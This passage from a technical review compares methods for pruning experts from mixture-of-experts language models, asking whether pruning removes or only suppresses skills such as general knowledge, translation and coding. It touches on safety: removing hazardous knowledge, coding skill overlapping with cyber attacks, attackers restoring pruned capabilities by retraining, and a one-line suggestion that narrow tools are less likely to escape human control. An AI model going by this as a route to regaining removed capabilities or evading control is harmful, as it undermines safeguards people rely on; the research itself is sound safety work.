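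| Expert | Tokens that select it | Gate weight | Output length | Contribution per token (REAP score) | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 240 |
| B | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | 60 |
| C | 300 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 360 |

If one of the two experts must be deleted, ranking by frequency or by total contribution would remove B. REAP would remove A, which does little even when the router selects it. Lasby and colleagues designed the score this way to spare specialist experts that run rarely but contribute a lot when they do. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes that pruning will remove knowledge of an unrelated subject. If a few stray tokens in the calibration data activate an expert for that subject, and it responds strongly, REAP will rank it high.

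Lasby and colleagues, most of whom work for the chip company Cerebras, tested REAP on models with between about 20 billion and one trillion parameters. They did no fine-tuning after pruning. On Qwen3-30B, the scores in per cent were:

| Experts deleted | Coding | Mathematics | Creative writing | Eight multiple-choice tests | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 77.9 |
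| 25% | 55.1 | 88.8 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| 50% | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

The columns describe models pruned with different calibration text. The researchers used programming text for the coding and multiple-choice tests, mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and stories for creative writing. When they deleted half the experts from the model calibrated on programming text, it lost less than two points in coding but 28 points on the general exam MMLU. Its MMLU score was still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a good deal of general knowledge remained accessible.

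Changing the calibration data reversed the pattern. When the models were calibrated on C4, another general web text dataset, multiple-choice scores were slightly higher, but coding performance collapsed and several pruned models could no longer produce coherent text. Calibrating on a mixture of data from several domains produced a model that was good at more tasks, but worse at each than a specialist.

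Pruning hurt the very large models less. The coding score of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, fell only from 63.1% to 62.4% after it lost half its experts, and Lasby and colleagues report a similarly small loss for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B. But Kimi-K2's score on tasks requiring several rounds of calls to outside tools fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration data included tool calls. Including a skill in the calibration data makes it more likely to survive pruning but doesn't guarantee it.

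### Deleting experts or merging them

Merging several experts into one, usually by averaging their weights, also saves memory and keeps something of each expert. Earlier studies found that merged models did better than pruned ones on multiple-choice tests, but Lasby and colleagues argue that merging is worse than pruning when a model has to write out an answer.

Their argument starts from what the router does with two experts, i and j. When it selects both for a token, it also decides how to mix them. Call i's share of their joint gate weight r:

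r(x) = gᵢ(x) / (gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(x))

This share changes from token to token. A merged expert contains one fixed mixture, so the router can no longer adjust it. Suppose i outputs 10 and j outputs 4, and their gate weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for one token but 0.1 and 0.9 for another. The original layer produces 9.4 for the first token and 4.6 for the second. An expert that blends the two equally produces 7 both times. No fixed blend can match both results. Under some simplifying assumptions, Lasby and colleagues show that the smallest possible error is approximately

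mean of (gᵢ + gⱼ)² × variance of r × mean of ‖Eᵢ − Eⱼ‖²

The error vanishes only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or if they do the same thing.

When an engineer deletes expert j, the router still controls each remaining expert separately. The deletion causes errors only on tokens that the router would have sent to j. The router sends those tokens to another expert instead, and the resulting error is at most j's gate weight, gⱼ, times the sum of the two experts' output norms. If j usually has a small gate weight and a small output, which is what a low REAP score means, deleting it changes little.

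Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't prove deletion is always better than merging. In the example above, deleting j would be worse than merging, because the second token depends almost entirely on j. Their argument for deletion applies best to models with many experts that each add a little, where an engineer can find plenty that hardly matter.

Excluding the largest models, coding scores fell by an average of 6.9% when the researchers deleted half the experts with REAP, and by more than 20% when they used either of two merging methods instead. Merging sometimes did better on multiple-choice questions. On Qwen3-30B, at the same level of compression, one merging method scored 54.2% and REAP scored 50.3%. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an averaged expert may be good enough to recognise a right answer but not to write one token by token.

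Rasymas and Kvedaras repeated the comparison on five of their company's own tasks. They compressed Qwen3-30B and a second model of about the same size, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, by 25% and by 50%. For merging they used a newer method, REAM, which takes the experts with the highest REAP scores and blends the others into them, so REAP and REAM keep nearly the same experts and differ mainly in what happens to the rest. The tasks ranged from sorting products into categories to writing complete marketing emails in HTML. Each task had 2,000 requests in 17 to 35 languages.

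REAP did significantly better in 16 of the 20 comparisons and REAM in two. The table shows how much of the original Qwen3-30B model's average score each method preserved.

| Method | Experts removed | Classification and extraction | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 25% | 101.5% | 93.6% |
| REAM | 25% | 97.7% | 62.5% |
| REAP | 50% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| REAM | 50% | 98.2% | 51.8% |

Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once per setting, so they can't say how much the figures would change with another calibration sample. Unlike older merging methods, REAM does not add gate weights together, a step that Lasby and colleagues' formula assumes. The result supports Lasby and colleagues' preference for deletion more clearly than their explanation for it.

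On the email task, about 90–95% of each significant loss in the compressed models came from answers that failed a basic requirement: they had invalid JSON (a data format that other programs must be able to read), a layout that broke on a phone, or text that never ended. For short descriptions of web domains, most of the failed answers in languages other than English had copied an English opening phrase from the prompt. The models often still had suitable content but failed to deliver it in the required form. A test that counts only acceptable answers would record these failures as lost ability.

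Calibration data can unintentionally erode a model's language abilities, though the evidence is mixed. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a study by Salim and colleagues, who pruned gpt-oss-20b and found that English calibration data worked well for seven languages. They also cite their own earlier study, in which English calibration data damaged performance in Lithuanian.

Deleting an expert removes all of its weights, but merging keeps a share of each original expert's weights in the merged expert, so traces of an unwanted skill may remain there. We don't know whether those traces would speed up relearning, because both groups compared only how well the compressed models worked.

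### Experts that work together

REAP scores each expert by itself, although the router always selects several at once. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, add the effect of deleting two experts that often contribute to the same token. Their method is called HOPE. For each pair of experts i and j, it records

Fᵢⱼ = mean of gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ · gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that select both

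If i and j are the same expert, this value is the mean of that expert's squared contribution, which is close to the square of its REAP score. The method then searches for the set of experts to delete that has the lowest total of these values, counting every expert and every pair in the set.

Suppose an engineer has to delete two of three experts. Their individual penalties are 1.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.5 for C. A and B often work together, so their pair value is 1.0, while each of the other two pairs has a value of 0.1. Each pair counts twice because the sum includes both Fᵢⱼ and Fⱼᵢ.

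- Deleting A and B costs 1.0 + 1.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.2.
- Deleting A and C costs 1.0 + 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.7.
- Deleting B and C costs 1.2 + 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9.

If the engineer scores each expert separately, A and B are the least harmful to delete, but counting pairs as well changes the choice to A and C. When Tseng and colleagues set all the pair values to zero, HOPE selected the same experts as REAP, so any difference between the methods comes from the pair values. In GLM-4.5-Air, one of the three models they used, the pair values were on average a third as large as the individual ones.

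They compared HOPE with four other methods in 54 combinations of model, calibration data, test suite and pruning rate. When they deleted 40–50% of the experts, HOPE's average rank was 1.58 out of five, and REAP came next with 2.42. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to fix problems in real software projects, HOPE beat REAP every time at these rates, by an average of 2.8 points and a maximum of 6.1. At lower rates, the methods' results were closer. This fits the theory, since deleting more experts breaks up more pairs.

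Switching the calibration data from one kind of programming text to another still substantially changed which experts the methods deleted. Tseng and colleagues used two sets, one of programming exercises and one of records of a model repairing software. Of the experts that HOPE deleted with either set, it deleted about 60% with both. For REAP, the figure was 61%. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same kind of data, the overlap was above 95%.

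*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OptEP, a method that searches for the set of experts whose combined output is closest to the full layer's on text from the target domain. It can then adjust the weights of the remaining experts to bring the output closer still. With that adjustment, Qwen3-235B kept 97% of its score on a mathematics test after losing three quarters of its experts.

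The adjustment trains the remaining experts to do part of the deleted experts' work, so deleting an expert may not remove all of its abilities. The remaining experts learn this work only for the kind of text in the calibration data. If that text involves an unwanted ability, the adjustment may preserve that ability too.

### Nobody aimed at the losses

EASY-EP, REAP, HOPE and OptEP all measure how much an expert contributes to text from the domain that the engineer wants to keep. None of them measures whether an expert holds unwanted knowledge. For example, one expert in a coding model might store facts about pathogens. If programming text never activates that expert, the engineer will probably delete it. If the expert also helps with long lists or technical abbreviations, it may score high on programming text and be kept, along with the facts about pathogens. In either case, knowledge in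 the attention weights or in shared experts remains. A specialist's losses outside its domain therefore depend on which experts that domain has in common with other subjects.

Tseng and colleagues' scores for Qwen3.5-35B show how arbitrary these losses can be. With programming exercises as calibration data and half the experts deleted, HOPE reduced the model's MMLU score from 65.2% to 29.8%, and REAP reduced it to 50.2%. With the software repair records, which are also coding data, HOPE left the higher score, 42.6% against 38.1% for REAP. Part of the variation may come from the format of the answers. On PopQA, a test of simple facts, the full model scored only 0.35%. After HOPE deleted half the experts using the programming exercises, it scored 10.2%, though the deletion can hardly have taught it new facts.

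Dong and colleagues tested their specialists on other subjects, but only on useful ones where they wanted scores to stay high. Lasby and colleagues did not fine-tune any pruned model. Tseng and colleagues did, but they used a billion tokens of solutions to programming problems, and programming was the skill they had tried to preserve. None of the three groups tested hazardous knowledge or tried to restore a subject that a specialist had lost, so their experiments can't show whether pruning removed capabilities or only suppressed them.

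An engineer could also use the same scores to remove an unwanted subject, by running text on that subject through the model and deleting the experts that score highest. Dong and colleagues did something similar to test whether experts specialise. For each of three subjects, they deleted the experts that were among the top 128 by gate weight for that subject but not for the other two. The score in mathematics fell from 77.1% to 67.3%, in coding from 63.3% to 55.7% and in science from 70.9% to 59.1%, while scores in the other subjects changed by little more than two points. The model kept more than 80% of its original score in each targeted subject, so most of each skill evidently did not depend on the experts specific to it. When the researchers picked the experts by EASY-EP scores instead, deleting those for coding lowered the coding score by only about one point.

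## A coding model that lost half, then three quarters, of its experts

Testing whether a pruned specialist can regain what it lost requires retraining it and then evaluating it outside its own domain. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, did part of this with a coding specialist made from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After losing three quarters of its experts, the model predicted ordinary conversation badly, but less than three hours of light retraining restored much of that ability. The recovery suggests suppression, but the evidence is weakened because the retraining data included ordinary conversation.

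### Half the experts, nearly the same code

Jha, an independent researcher, wanted a coding assistant small enough to run on a personal computer. The original model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert, and the router selects eight of the 256 for each token. The calibration data was 2,047 conversations, about 70% of them programming exercises, tool calls and records of an agent repairing software, and the rest general. The main series of pruned models used REAP, which ranks experts by the average size of their contribution when the router selects them.

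The two coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, contain 164 and 378 short Python problems. A computer runs the model's code, and the score is the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Jha also measured perplexity on programming and general conversations that were not in the calibration data.

| Experts kept | Parameters | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
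|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 0.890 | 0.772 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 27.0 billion | 0.890 | 0.759 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 19.0 billion | 0.896 | 0.728 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 0.860 | 0.733 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 0.787 | 0.659 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

The rise from 0.890 to 0.896 on HumanEval+ is a net gain of one problem, because the half-size model solved five problems that the original had failed and failed four that the original had solved. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to +4.3 points, so a small loss is possible. On MBPP+, which also tests the specialist in its own domain, the score fell by 4.5 points, which is too large a drop to be chance.

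The damage to general conversation was much greater, and the way the original model routes tokens helps to explain why. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded which experts the same model uses for Python code and for Wikipedia text. In each layer, the 128 experts used most for code handled 81.3% of the routing for code, compared with only 38.0% for the 128 used most for Wikipedia text. The two groups shared about 58 experts, slightly fewer than the 64 expected from two random halves. Keeping only the half used most for code therefore deletes more than half of the experts used most for Wikipedia text.

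### Experts that every subject needs

If code and encyclopedic text prefer different experts, it might seem that a coding specialist needs only those that are specific to code. Jha tested this with a "contrastive" score:

score of an expert = average contribution per token of coding text ÷ average contribution per token of general text

Suppose expert A contributes 5 on both kinds of text, and expert B contributes 0.2 on code and 0.02 on general text. A's ratio is 1 and B's is 10, so this rule would keep B and delete A, although A contributes 25 times as much on code. In the experiment, the model that kept the half of its experts with the highest ratios solved only 20.1% of the HumanEval+ problems. The rule had deleted experts that do a lot of work on every kind of input. By Jha's account, that work includes handling syntax and formatting.

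Jha got a better result with the opposite approach, which first reserved places for the experts used most on general text. With only a quarter of the experts kept, the model scored 0.829 on HumanEval+, compared with 0.787 for plain REAP. A good coding specialist therefore keeps many experts that are also used for other subjects.

As a control, Jha deleted experts at random. With a random half of its experts left, Qwen solved 31.1% of the HumanEval+ problems, and the average over three random selections was 26.8%. Which experts remain matters a great deal, so the model does not simply have twice as many as it needs. The measured damage from random pruning also depends on the test. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, deleted a random half of the same model's experts, and it lost only 18.8% of its score on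 biomedical writing and extraction tasks. Some of the difference is probably due to scoring, because one wrong symbol can make a program fail while a flawed summary still earns partial credit.

Jha then repeated the study on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 30 layers. Each layer has 128 experts and an ordinary feed-forward network that processes every token. Routing mass, one of the other scoring rules, adds up the gate weight an expert receives, regardless of the size of its output. The table shows HumanEval+ scores.

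| Rule for keeping experts | Qwen, half kept | Qwen, quarter kept | Gemma, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 0.896 | 0.787 | 0.762 |
| Routing mass | 0.872 | could not complete the test | 0.890 |
| Contrastive | 0.201 | could not complete the test | 0.640 |
| Random | 0.311 | could not complete the test | 0.091 |
| Original model | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.927 |

REAP was the best rule for Qwen, but it lowered Gemma's score by 16.5 points, while pruning by routing mass left Gemma almost as good as the original model. With a quarter of its experts left, Gemma scored zero under REAP. Jha offers no explanation for the reversal. On Gemma, the two rules overlapped on only 52% of the experts to keep. A pruning rule that destroys an unwanted ability in one model may not do so in another.

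### A good perplexity from a broken model

Qwen with a random half of its experts had a perplexity of 4.82 on code, better than the original's 5.38, but its solve rate on HumanEval+ was 57.9 percentage points lower. This is possible because the model doesn't write anything in a perplexity test. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each token of a correct text, given the tokens before it. Where the model would have chosen a wrong token, the test continues with the correct one.

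Suppose a damaged model makes a fatal error once in every 100 tokens, on average, when generating code. A 200-token program then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no such error. In a perplexity test, the same model might give the correct token one-twentieth of its earlier probability at those points and perform as well as before everywhere else. Its average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 20 = 0.03, which would raise a perplexity of 5.38 only to 5.54.

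The format of the text can change a model's perplexity more than pruning does. Gemma expects special markers around each turn of a conversation. The unpruned model writes good code, but Jha measured its perplexity at 170.8 with the markers and 12.2 without them, so the study's Gemma figures come from text without markers. Chen and Yao found a milder mismatch between perplexity and ability when they tried different ways of running Qwen with fewer experts per token. The setting with the lowest perplexity scored 1.10 points below the original on the general exam MMLU, while another setting showed no detectable loss.

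These results make it hard to say what Qwen lost when its perplexity on general chat rose to 12.00 and then to 30.9. It became much worse at predicting general chat, but Jha did not test whether it could still answer questions about history or medicine. A personal blog post, *Pruning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for RTX 5090* (2026), reports scores of 0% in two MMLU categories after pruning with code-only calibration data. Guessing would score higher, so part of the drop may have occurred because the model failed to give usable answers.

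Yamaguchi and colleagues did test general abilities after pruning the same model for biomedicine. With half of the experts deleted, its combined score for following instructions, school mathematics, coding and MMLU was 0.689. When they added 128 general conversations to the calibration data and again kept half of the experts, the score was 0.915. They could therefore have preserved much of the lost general ability by keeping different experts, without keeping more of them.

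### Three hours of light retraining

Jha tried to repair the version of Qwen that kept a quarter of its experts. The original model wrote new answers to the 2,047 calibration prompts, and the pruned model trained on the 1,863 exchanges that were short enough, learning to reproduce the answers but not the prompts.

The surviving routed experts stayed frozen, and a comparison of the files afterwards confirmed that not one byte of them had changed. The router was free to change completely. For the attention steps and the shared expert, Jha used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves a weight matrix W in place and learns a small correction to it:

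W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Jha chose a width of 64, so correcting a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix takes 2 × 2,048 × 64 = 262,144 new numbers, about 6% of the 4.2 million in W. In total, training adjusted 95.2 million numbers, 0.86% of the model, and took less than three hours on one desktop machine.

| Measure | Original | Quarter of experts kept | After retraining |
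|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.890 | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| MBPP+ | 0.772 | 0.659 | 0.685 |
| Perplexity on code | 5.38 | 5.45 | 4.85 |
| Perplexity on general chat | 5.20 | 30.9 | 9.4 |

Retraining recovered about half of what the model had lost on HumanEval+ and about a quarter on MBPP+. After pruning, the model solved 60 fewer problems across both tests, and retraining raised the total by 19, just under a third of the loss. Jha writes that retraining restored "the majority of the lost capability", which is too generous for coding. The gain is probably real, because the model newly solved 43 problems and newly failed 24, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

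General conversation improved more. The average loss per token gives a fairer picture here than perplexity, which is its exponential and so exaggerates large losses. The average loss was 1.65 for the original model, 3.43 after pruning and 2.24 after retraining, so retraining reversed two thirds of the increase. The retrained model also predicted general chat better than the model that had kept half of its experts and had not been retrained.

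Since the routed experts stayed frozen, the improvement must have come from using them differently or from changes to the parts that every token passes through, but the experiment can't separate the two. With 64 experts left per layer, the router has only about 5 million of the 95.2 million trained parameters. In *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, Hyeon and Do (2026) retrained only the router, again using the original model's predictions as the target. They report consistent recovery after pruning, merging and other kinds of compression, with larger gains in models that have many small experts. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from a router that has not adapted to the deletions.

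Some of the lost ability may come back without any training. ManniX-ITA's model card *Qwen3.6-27B-A3B-Coder* describes another coding specialist pruned from the same Qwen model, and claims that running ten experts per token instead of eight restores the specialist's ability to follow instructions. Nobody seems to have checked this independently, but if it is right, the remaining weights still contained that ability.

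Twice in Jha's project, the software silently tested the pruned model without its retraining, so the scores showed no recovery. In one case, the updates were so small that rounding erased them when they were added to the weights. A relearning test with the same bug could seem to prove that a capability was gone.

### Did old knowledge come back?

The experiment shows that a heavily pruned model can become much better at general conversation for very little money. It doesn't show that the model recovered knowledge it had before pruning, because the retraining data could have taught it what the test measured. About 30% of the calibration prompts were general ones, and the original model, which still had all its knowledge, generated the answers. Jha was trying to make a useful assistant and had no reason to leave out the general prompts or the original model's answers.

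The calibration conversations contained 3.15 million tokens, and the retraining set was probably of similar size. A network with random weights could not learn to predict English conversation at a perplexity of 9.4 from so little text, so most of that ability must have been in the surviving weights, including the attention steps and the shared expert. But a coding model needs grammar and everyday vocabulary to understand requests and write comments, so their survival is little evidence about what happened to knowledge that coding doesn't require.

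A model could easily lose such knowledge with little change in its perplexity. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in general chat depend on pharmacology, and that losing the subject raises a model's loss on those tokens by 2.0. Its average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.02, and its perplexity goes from 9.4 to 9.6. Two retrained models could therefore have nearly the same perplexity even if only one of them had lost its knowledge of pharmacology.

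Jha also had no filtered version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for comparison. An easier check would have been to retrain the pruned model on the coding exchanges alone and ask it about general facts, which it could not have learned from that data.

Access to the original model also matters. If a company prunes a private model and publishes only the small version, an attacker can't use the original to write training answers and would have to find them elsewhere. That obstacle doesn't exist for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose full weights are public.

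### Why the quarter-size model failed

Deep pruning could have hurt coding by deleting experts that particular problems need, such as experts for sorting or handling dates, or by leaving the whole network with too little capacity. To distinguish these explanations, Jha had the original model read its own solutions and measured the share of gate weight that went to experts missing from the quarter-size model. If the loss of specific experts had caused the failures, this share should have been clearly higher for the problems that the quarter-size model failed.

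The difference was only 1.0 percentage point (confidence interval −0.7 to +2.6). On MBPP+ alone it was 2.5 points, which is small but statistically significant. On average, between 49% and 60% of the gate weight went to deleted experts, so the small model had lost about half of its usual processing on both easy and hard problems. Jha concludes that the loss was diffuse.

Another experiment pointed the same way, though it was less informative. Jha tried to measure each expert's importance by switching random halves of the experts off and on 2,000 times and comparing the loss. The results were almost pure noise. When Jha split the data in two and used each part to pick the 64 most important experts in each layer, the two lists shared an average of 16.7 experts, compared with 16.0 expected by chance. Either no single expert mattered much for these texts, or 2,000 comparisons were too few to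 find the ones that did.

Some of the failures were also easy to correct. Jha gave each model one more attempt at every problem it had failed and showed it a failing test with the expected output. The quarter-size model gained 3.9 points more than the full model did. The hint revealed part of the answer, but the quarter-size model evidently still had some of the skill it needed for problems it had failed on the first attempt.

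All of these problems were short Python tasks, and Jha had chosen the surviving experts to preserve coding, so the finding of diffuse loss applies to the domain the specialist was supposed to keep. The deleted experts might have held much more of the model's ability in subjects that the calibration data barely touches. Testing this would require running the same analysis on questions about, say, biology or law.

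### What happened to translation

Jha contrasts the coding result with that of Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), who pruned gpt-oss-20b for translation in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*. They write that parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of weights, "are insufficient to recover entire pruned parameter blocks". On that reading, light retraining works for coding but not for translation.

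The evidence for a contrast is weak because Martin and colleagues report no test of a lighter method. They trained all of the weights in both of their retraining experiments. *ESTS at WMT26* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) describes them doing the same for a translation contest, also without a comparison. The two projects also used different models, and gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts per layer, so each one holds a larger share of the network. Light retraining may well fail for translation, but neither paper shows that it does.

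Their results with full retraining are more useful here. They made the 10,000 training examples by having the original model translate English passages into German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. The scores below are averaged over those languages and come from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1.

| Experts deleted | Retraining | From English | Into English |
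|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.926 | 0.958 |
| 50% | none | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| 69% | none | 0.819 | 0.899 |
| 69% | 10,000 examples | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| 75% | 10,000 examples | 0.869 | 0.936 |
| 87.5% | 10,000 examples | 0.812 | 0.930 |

With 87.5% of its experts deleted and no retraining, the model produced no valid answers. Each layer had only four experts left, and the model uses four for every token, so every token went through all of them. After retraining, it translated into English almost as well as the original, although every training example translated out of English. The examples did contain foreign sentences, but about 2,000 per language would hardly teach a model to read Japanese, so most of that skill must have survived the pruning. This is better evidence of survival than the drop in Qwen's perplexity on general chat, because the training examples did not directly teach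 the skill being tested. But Martin and colleagues had tried to preserve translation, and they tested no other skill.

Martin and colleagues think that deep pruning mainly disrupts the model's ability to complete a task. Before retraining, the pruned models often produced malformed answers or endless loops. The translations they did finish could still be good, though those may have been the easier sentences. A separate run on Egyptian Arabic and Bengali suggests that retraining repairs the form of the answers faster and more completely than the knowledge of the languages. After retraining, a model with a quarter of its experts failed to give a valid answer only 0.05% of the time, less often than the original, but its translations were still noticeably worse.

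They also found that a skill can survive without appearing in the calibration data. When they selected experts using only German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, translation to and from Russian, Spanish and Mandarin held up about equally well. With 75% of experts deleted, selections made for two different languages still shared most of their experts.

### Coding skill and cyber misuse

The overlap in skills between coding and cyber attacks is probably greater than the overlap in experts between German and Russian. To find and exploit a flaw in a program, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, write programs, run tools and correct mistakes. Jha's calibration data contained programming exercises, tool calls and records of an agent repairing software, so Jha deliberately kept the experts that contribute to this kind of work. The specialist has probably kept most of the original model's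 usefulness to an attacker. Jha did not measure cyber skills, so this is an inference, and the model may have lost some specific knowledge, such as details of known vulnerabilities.

Pruning also reduces the memory needed to run the model. The full model takes up 38 gigabytes at eight bits per weight. With half of its experts deleted and about four bits per weight, it takes up 11.4 gigabytes and still solves 90.2% of the HumanEval+ problems. Pruning accounts for only part of this reduction, since storing all of the experts at about two bits per weight shrinks the model to 13.0 gigabytes with a score of 89.6%. Jha advises reducing the precision to three bits before deleting any experts.

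A company that wants a coding assistant without knowledge of pathogens could hope that programming and pathogen knowledge depend on different experts. Such a separation is much less likely for cyber attacks. Any rule that selects experts for their contribution to programming will favour those that help to write an exploit, and deleting them would make the assistant worse at programming.

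## Whether skills sit in parts that can be cut out

Deleting part of a network removes a capability only if the weights that support it are all in that part. Jha's analysis of the coding specialist pointed to a diffuse loss, which suggests that coding skill, at least, is widely spread. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how skills are distributed within small test networks and a language model with about a billion parameters. None of these were MoE models, so the researchers mostly deleted single neurons instead of experts. A neuron, the smallest unit of a feed-forward network, computes one number from the incoming vector, and that number sets how strongly the neuron contributes to the output.

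Michaud and colleagues are motivated partly by safety. A coding assistant built from a general model can also answer questions about Roman history, recipes and medicine. They argue that a narrower model might have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to biological or chemical weapons, and might be easier to understand and verify. They also suggest that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might be less likely to escape human control.

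### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Training a model only on narrow data is the obvious way to make it narrow, but it can fail. To show how, Michaud and colleagues designed a task based on parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The network receives 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. Each control bit stands for a fixed group of four ordinary bits, and the groups don't overlap. The network has to give the parity of a single group if only that group's control bit is on, and the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups if all four control bits are on.

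Suppose the four groups are 1011, 0000, 1100 and 0001. Their parities are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The 16 bits contain six ones, so their joint parity is 0. A network that has already computed the four small parities can get this answer from them, because they include an even number of ones. Without those parities, the problem is very hard. Changing any one of the 16 bits changes the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of them does no better than guessing.

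When trained on a mixture of the four small tasks and the 16-bit task, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit task, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task alone learned it within two billion examples. The successful networks had two layers of neurons. Networks with one layer learned more slowly and less often, even with enough extra neurons to match the total size. This fits the explanation that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them.

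Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and point out that developers can train many narrow systems, such as self-driving car software, on narrow data. But when a skill depends on simpler ones, a developer may have to train a general model before cutting it down. The specialised model must then keep the simpler skills, so an unwanted skill that also builds on them would keep part of its foundation.

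### Keeping one of two skills

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks. Each family had three small tasks and one that combined them. They then tried to preserve the networks' ability to do one family's combined task while destroying their ability to do the other's. The two combined tasks used different bits, so the problem did not require them to share neurons.

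To decide which neurons to delete, they switched off each one in turn and measured the effect on the wanted task:

score of a neuron = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

The researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. A network can't learn the combined task from scratch in so few steps, so part of the mechanism must have survived. Relearning tests rely on this reasoning, and the researchers also ran one on the unwanted task. Even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little training often brought back some of the unwanted skill.

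The outcome depended on the random seed used in training. In some networks, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to destroy the unwanted one permanently, while in others of the same design, many neurons were important to both. Successfully removing a skill from one model is therefore weak evidence that it can be removed from another, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

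Michaud and colleagues got a better result by training the network to gather the wanted skill into fewer neurons before they deleted anything. For 10,000 steps, they trained it only on the wanted task and added a penalty to the loss, called the group lasso:

R = Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights), summed over all neurons

The group lasso penalty tends to gather a skill into fewer neurons. Suppose part of a network has to double a number. One neuron can do this with an input weight and an output weight of 1.41, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. Two neurons can also share the work, with all of their weights at 1. The squares of the weights add up to 4 in both cases, so a penalty on that sum would be the same for both. The group lasso penalty is 2.00 for the single neuron but 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 for the pair, so training tends to move the work into one neuron. The penalty also shrinks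 any neuron that the wanted task doesn't use.

After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill. They could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning, so by the standard of a short relearning test, they had removed it. The extra training probably explains much of this result, since it shrank unused weights wherever they were. REAP and the other expert-pruning methods described earlier have no such step before deletion, so they depend on how the original training arranged the skills.

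### Handwritten digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with two other ways of making a small specialist network: training it from scratch and distilling it from a larger teacher. In the simpler comparison, the specialist had to recognise even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. The original network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7% of all test digits. They counted the neurons and training examples each specialist needed to reach 97% on even digits. For a network of a given size, pruning needed fewer examples than the other methods. Only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

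The language model was Llama-3.2-1B, and the narrow skill was predicting Python code. Its predictions worsened quickly as neurons were deleted, but a little training on Python repaired the damage. Pruning and then retraining worked better than applying the group lasso first. For a given size and amount of data, a pruned and retrained model also predicted Python much better than one trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers call this result tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

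When Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama, their choice of which parts to delete made little difference after further training. In one version, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the entries in the vectors that pass between layers, choosing those that seemed least important for Python. After 5,365 training steps, this model matched the original's loss of about 1.3. A model with randomly chosen parts removed reached 1.301 at the same point. They conclude that Llama doesn't seem to have separate groups of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that their method could identify.

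The method may be partly responsible for this result. Switching off every part in turn would have taken too long, so the study estimated each part's importance from gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. These estimates correlated well with the measured effect of deletion for neurons (0.80) but barely for entries in the vectors between layers (0.05), so the ranking of those entries was little better than random. Jha found that deleting experts at random was disastrous for coding, but did not retrain those models. The two results are compatible if retraining can repair the damage from a bad choice of parts as well as from a good one.

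Neither experiment tested the safety motive. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not check whether the digit networks still recognised odd digits or whether the pruned Llama models retained any knowledge outside Python. They also leave open whether strong narrow models are possible. If a general model's ability consists of many separate task-specific mechanisms, a developer should be able to transfer the relevant ones to a smaller model. But if it comes from a single general method of reasoning, there may be no narrow part that is as capable as the whole.

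### Two earlier approaches

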